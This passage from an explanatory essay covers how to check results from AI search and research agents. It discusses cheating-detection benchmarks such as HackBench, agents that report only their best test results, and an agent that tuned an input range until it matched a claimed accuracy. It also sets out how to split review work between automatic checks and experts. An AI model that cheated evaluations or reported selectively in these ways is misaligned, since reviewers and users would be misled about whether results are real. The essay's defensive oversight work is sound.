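Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 from the unchecked runs, and the best remaining score, 2.63599, matched the best from the checked runs. With two runs per configuration, the second agent therefore didn't measurably improve the final score. It could still help catch a false score between 2.64 and 2.88, which the area limit would allow. The paper doesn't report how often the agent rejected legitimate programs, so the 7.8% and 16.6% are rates of suspected, not confirmed, cheating.

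Shortcuts are also harder to find when the reviewer has more material to search. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found a language-model judge highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating on programming problems. *HackBench*, from the same paper as Li and colleagues' benchmark-writing experiment, instead requires the reviewer to search the long logs of research agents for the exact commands the agent used to cheat. 杨 (2026) reports in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, a Chinese news report, that a typical log has over a million characters and that logs contain 264 commands on average, of which typically only one is used to cheat.

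HackBench scores reviewers by *F1*, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged commands that really cheated, and *recall* is the share of cheating commands that the reviewer flagged. With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100. Muse Wonder scored 61.47, and every other model scored below 53. A reviewer could get an F1 of about 65 by finding 65 of 100 cheating commands and wrongly flagging 35 others, or by finding 92 and wrongly flagging 92 others. Newer models may do better, but a search that relied on any of the tested models would miss many shortcuts, raise many false alarms, or both.

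All 169 logs contain cheating. It occurred naturally in 41, and the researchers planted it in the other 128. The results therefore don't show how often a model would flag a log with no cheating. Even a low false-positive rate matters when most candidate programs don't cheat. Suppose 2% of 10,000 programs cheat, and a reviewer flags 65% of those and 5% of the rest. The reviewer would flag 130 programs that cheat and 490 that don't, so about four in five flags would be wrong.

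### What the finished paper leaves out

After the search, reviewers often see only the winning program or a paper about it. Luo and colleagues found that the systems Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 used test results when deciding which experiments to report. If a system tries five methods on the test data and reports only the best, its paper can look sound because it omits the other four.

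The researchers asked a language model to detect such faults. Given only the paper, it had an accuracy of 51%, about chance, and an F1 of 0.48. When it also had the logs and code, accuracy rose to 74% and F1 to 0.75. The test didn't measure human reviewers, but a human reading only the paper would lack the same information. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code. For an evolved solver, the logs should include every candidate's score and the number of times the held-out test was used.

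A reviewer can find a fault in the logs and still give too much credit to a correct number. In one AUTOMAT task, the agent had to check a claim that a model of metal alloys was about 89% accurate for samples within a certain temperature range. The agent didn't know which of 35 inputs was the temperature and picked the wrong one. It then tried several ranges and kept the one with the accuracy closest to 89%. The result, 88.94%, matched the claim almost exactly but was not evidence about the intended temperatures.

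The automatic judge detected the wrong input and gave the attempt 2 out of 5 for scientific rigour, but it still gave 4 overall, which counted as a success. A materials scientist who wanted to use the model at those temperatures should reject the result. Requiring a minimum score for rigour would have prevented the attempt from passing.

Sometimes no automatic check is available. Georgiev and colleagues also searched for small *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, a language model derived formulas for the sizes of the new sets, and the researchers checked the formulas against the actual sizes for several primes. In four dimensions, there was no exact formula to compare, and the proof was too difficult for the system they used to write computer-checked proofs, so they had to check it by hand.

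### When the experts are wrong

Experts may disagree even when they have the same evidence. Huang and colleagues report that materials scientists often gave more credit than the judge for a partial reproduction, because they knew how difficult the work was. This is a difference in standards, and a clearer definition of success would reduce it. Only one expert scored each attempt, usually someone who had written the original study, so how far the experts would have agreed with one another is unknown. Without that figure, 0.69 can't show whether the judge was less consistent than a second expert would have been.

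An expert may also reject a correct result because it contradicts what the field expects. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues studied how small a certain ratio can be for a non-negative function. The ratio is the largest overlap between the function and a mirror image slid across it, divided by the square of the function's total area. A function with a simple formula gives π/2, or about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured to be the minimum. Later functions brought the ratio down to 1.510. A reviewer who trusted the conjecture would have treated the improvement as an error.

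Mathematicians have proved that the ratio can't go below 1.28, so a claim of 1.2 must be wrong, but a claim of 1.5 can't be rejected without checking. If the function consists of steps of equal width, a program can calculate the ratio exactly, whatever the reviewer expects. Reviewers should say whether a limit is proved or merely expected before using it to reject a candidate.

### Dividing the work

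Automatic checks should examine every candidate, since computers can apply the same test thousands of times. Reading 10,000 programs at 20 minutes each would take an expert more than 3,300 hours. Experts can use their time better by reviewing the evaluator, the leading candidates and a random sample.

Experts should review the evaluator first because a fault in it can affect every score. They can run it on programs they know to be right or wrong and look for hidden conventions that would make it reject valid work. They should repeat these checks whenever someone changes the evaluator.

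Expert reviewers should read the leading candidates during the search as well as at the end, particularly after a sudden jump in the score. Later candidates may inherit a shortcut from an early winner, so finding it on the first day can save most of the computing time. A language model can flag other programs for the experts to read, but they should still read the leading candidates themselves, even if the model approves them.

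A random sample shows how often the evaluator makes mistakes among ordinary candidates, including those it rejected. If 5% of candidates have a certain fault, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. If only one program in 10,000 has the fault, the chance is 0.6%, but experts who also read the highest-scoring programs will see that program if it has the top score. The sample also shows how many shortcuts a language-model reviewer misses and how many programs it flags that take none. Reading 60 sampled programs and the 20 with the highest scores would take about 27 hours.

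Two experts should score some of the same programs independently, so the team can measure their agreement. The experts should record their verdicts before reading the agent's own account of its success. In AUTOMAT, for example, the experts did not see the agents' final answers or self-assessments.

An expert who doubts a program's result should propose a test that could show whether the result is real. For the heat solver with an unexpectedly small error, the physicist might choose a finer grid and the starting profile sin(2πx). If the error behaves as it would for a better method, the program stays in the archive even though she did not expect it to work. If the program fails, the evaluator can apply the same test to every later candidate.
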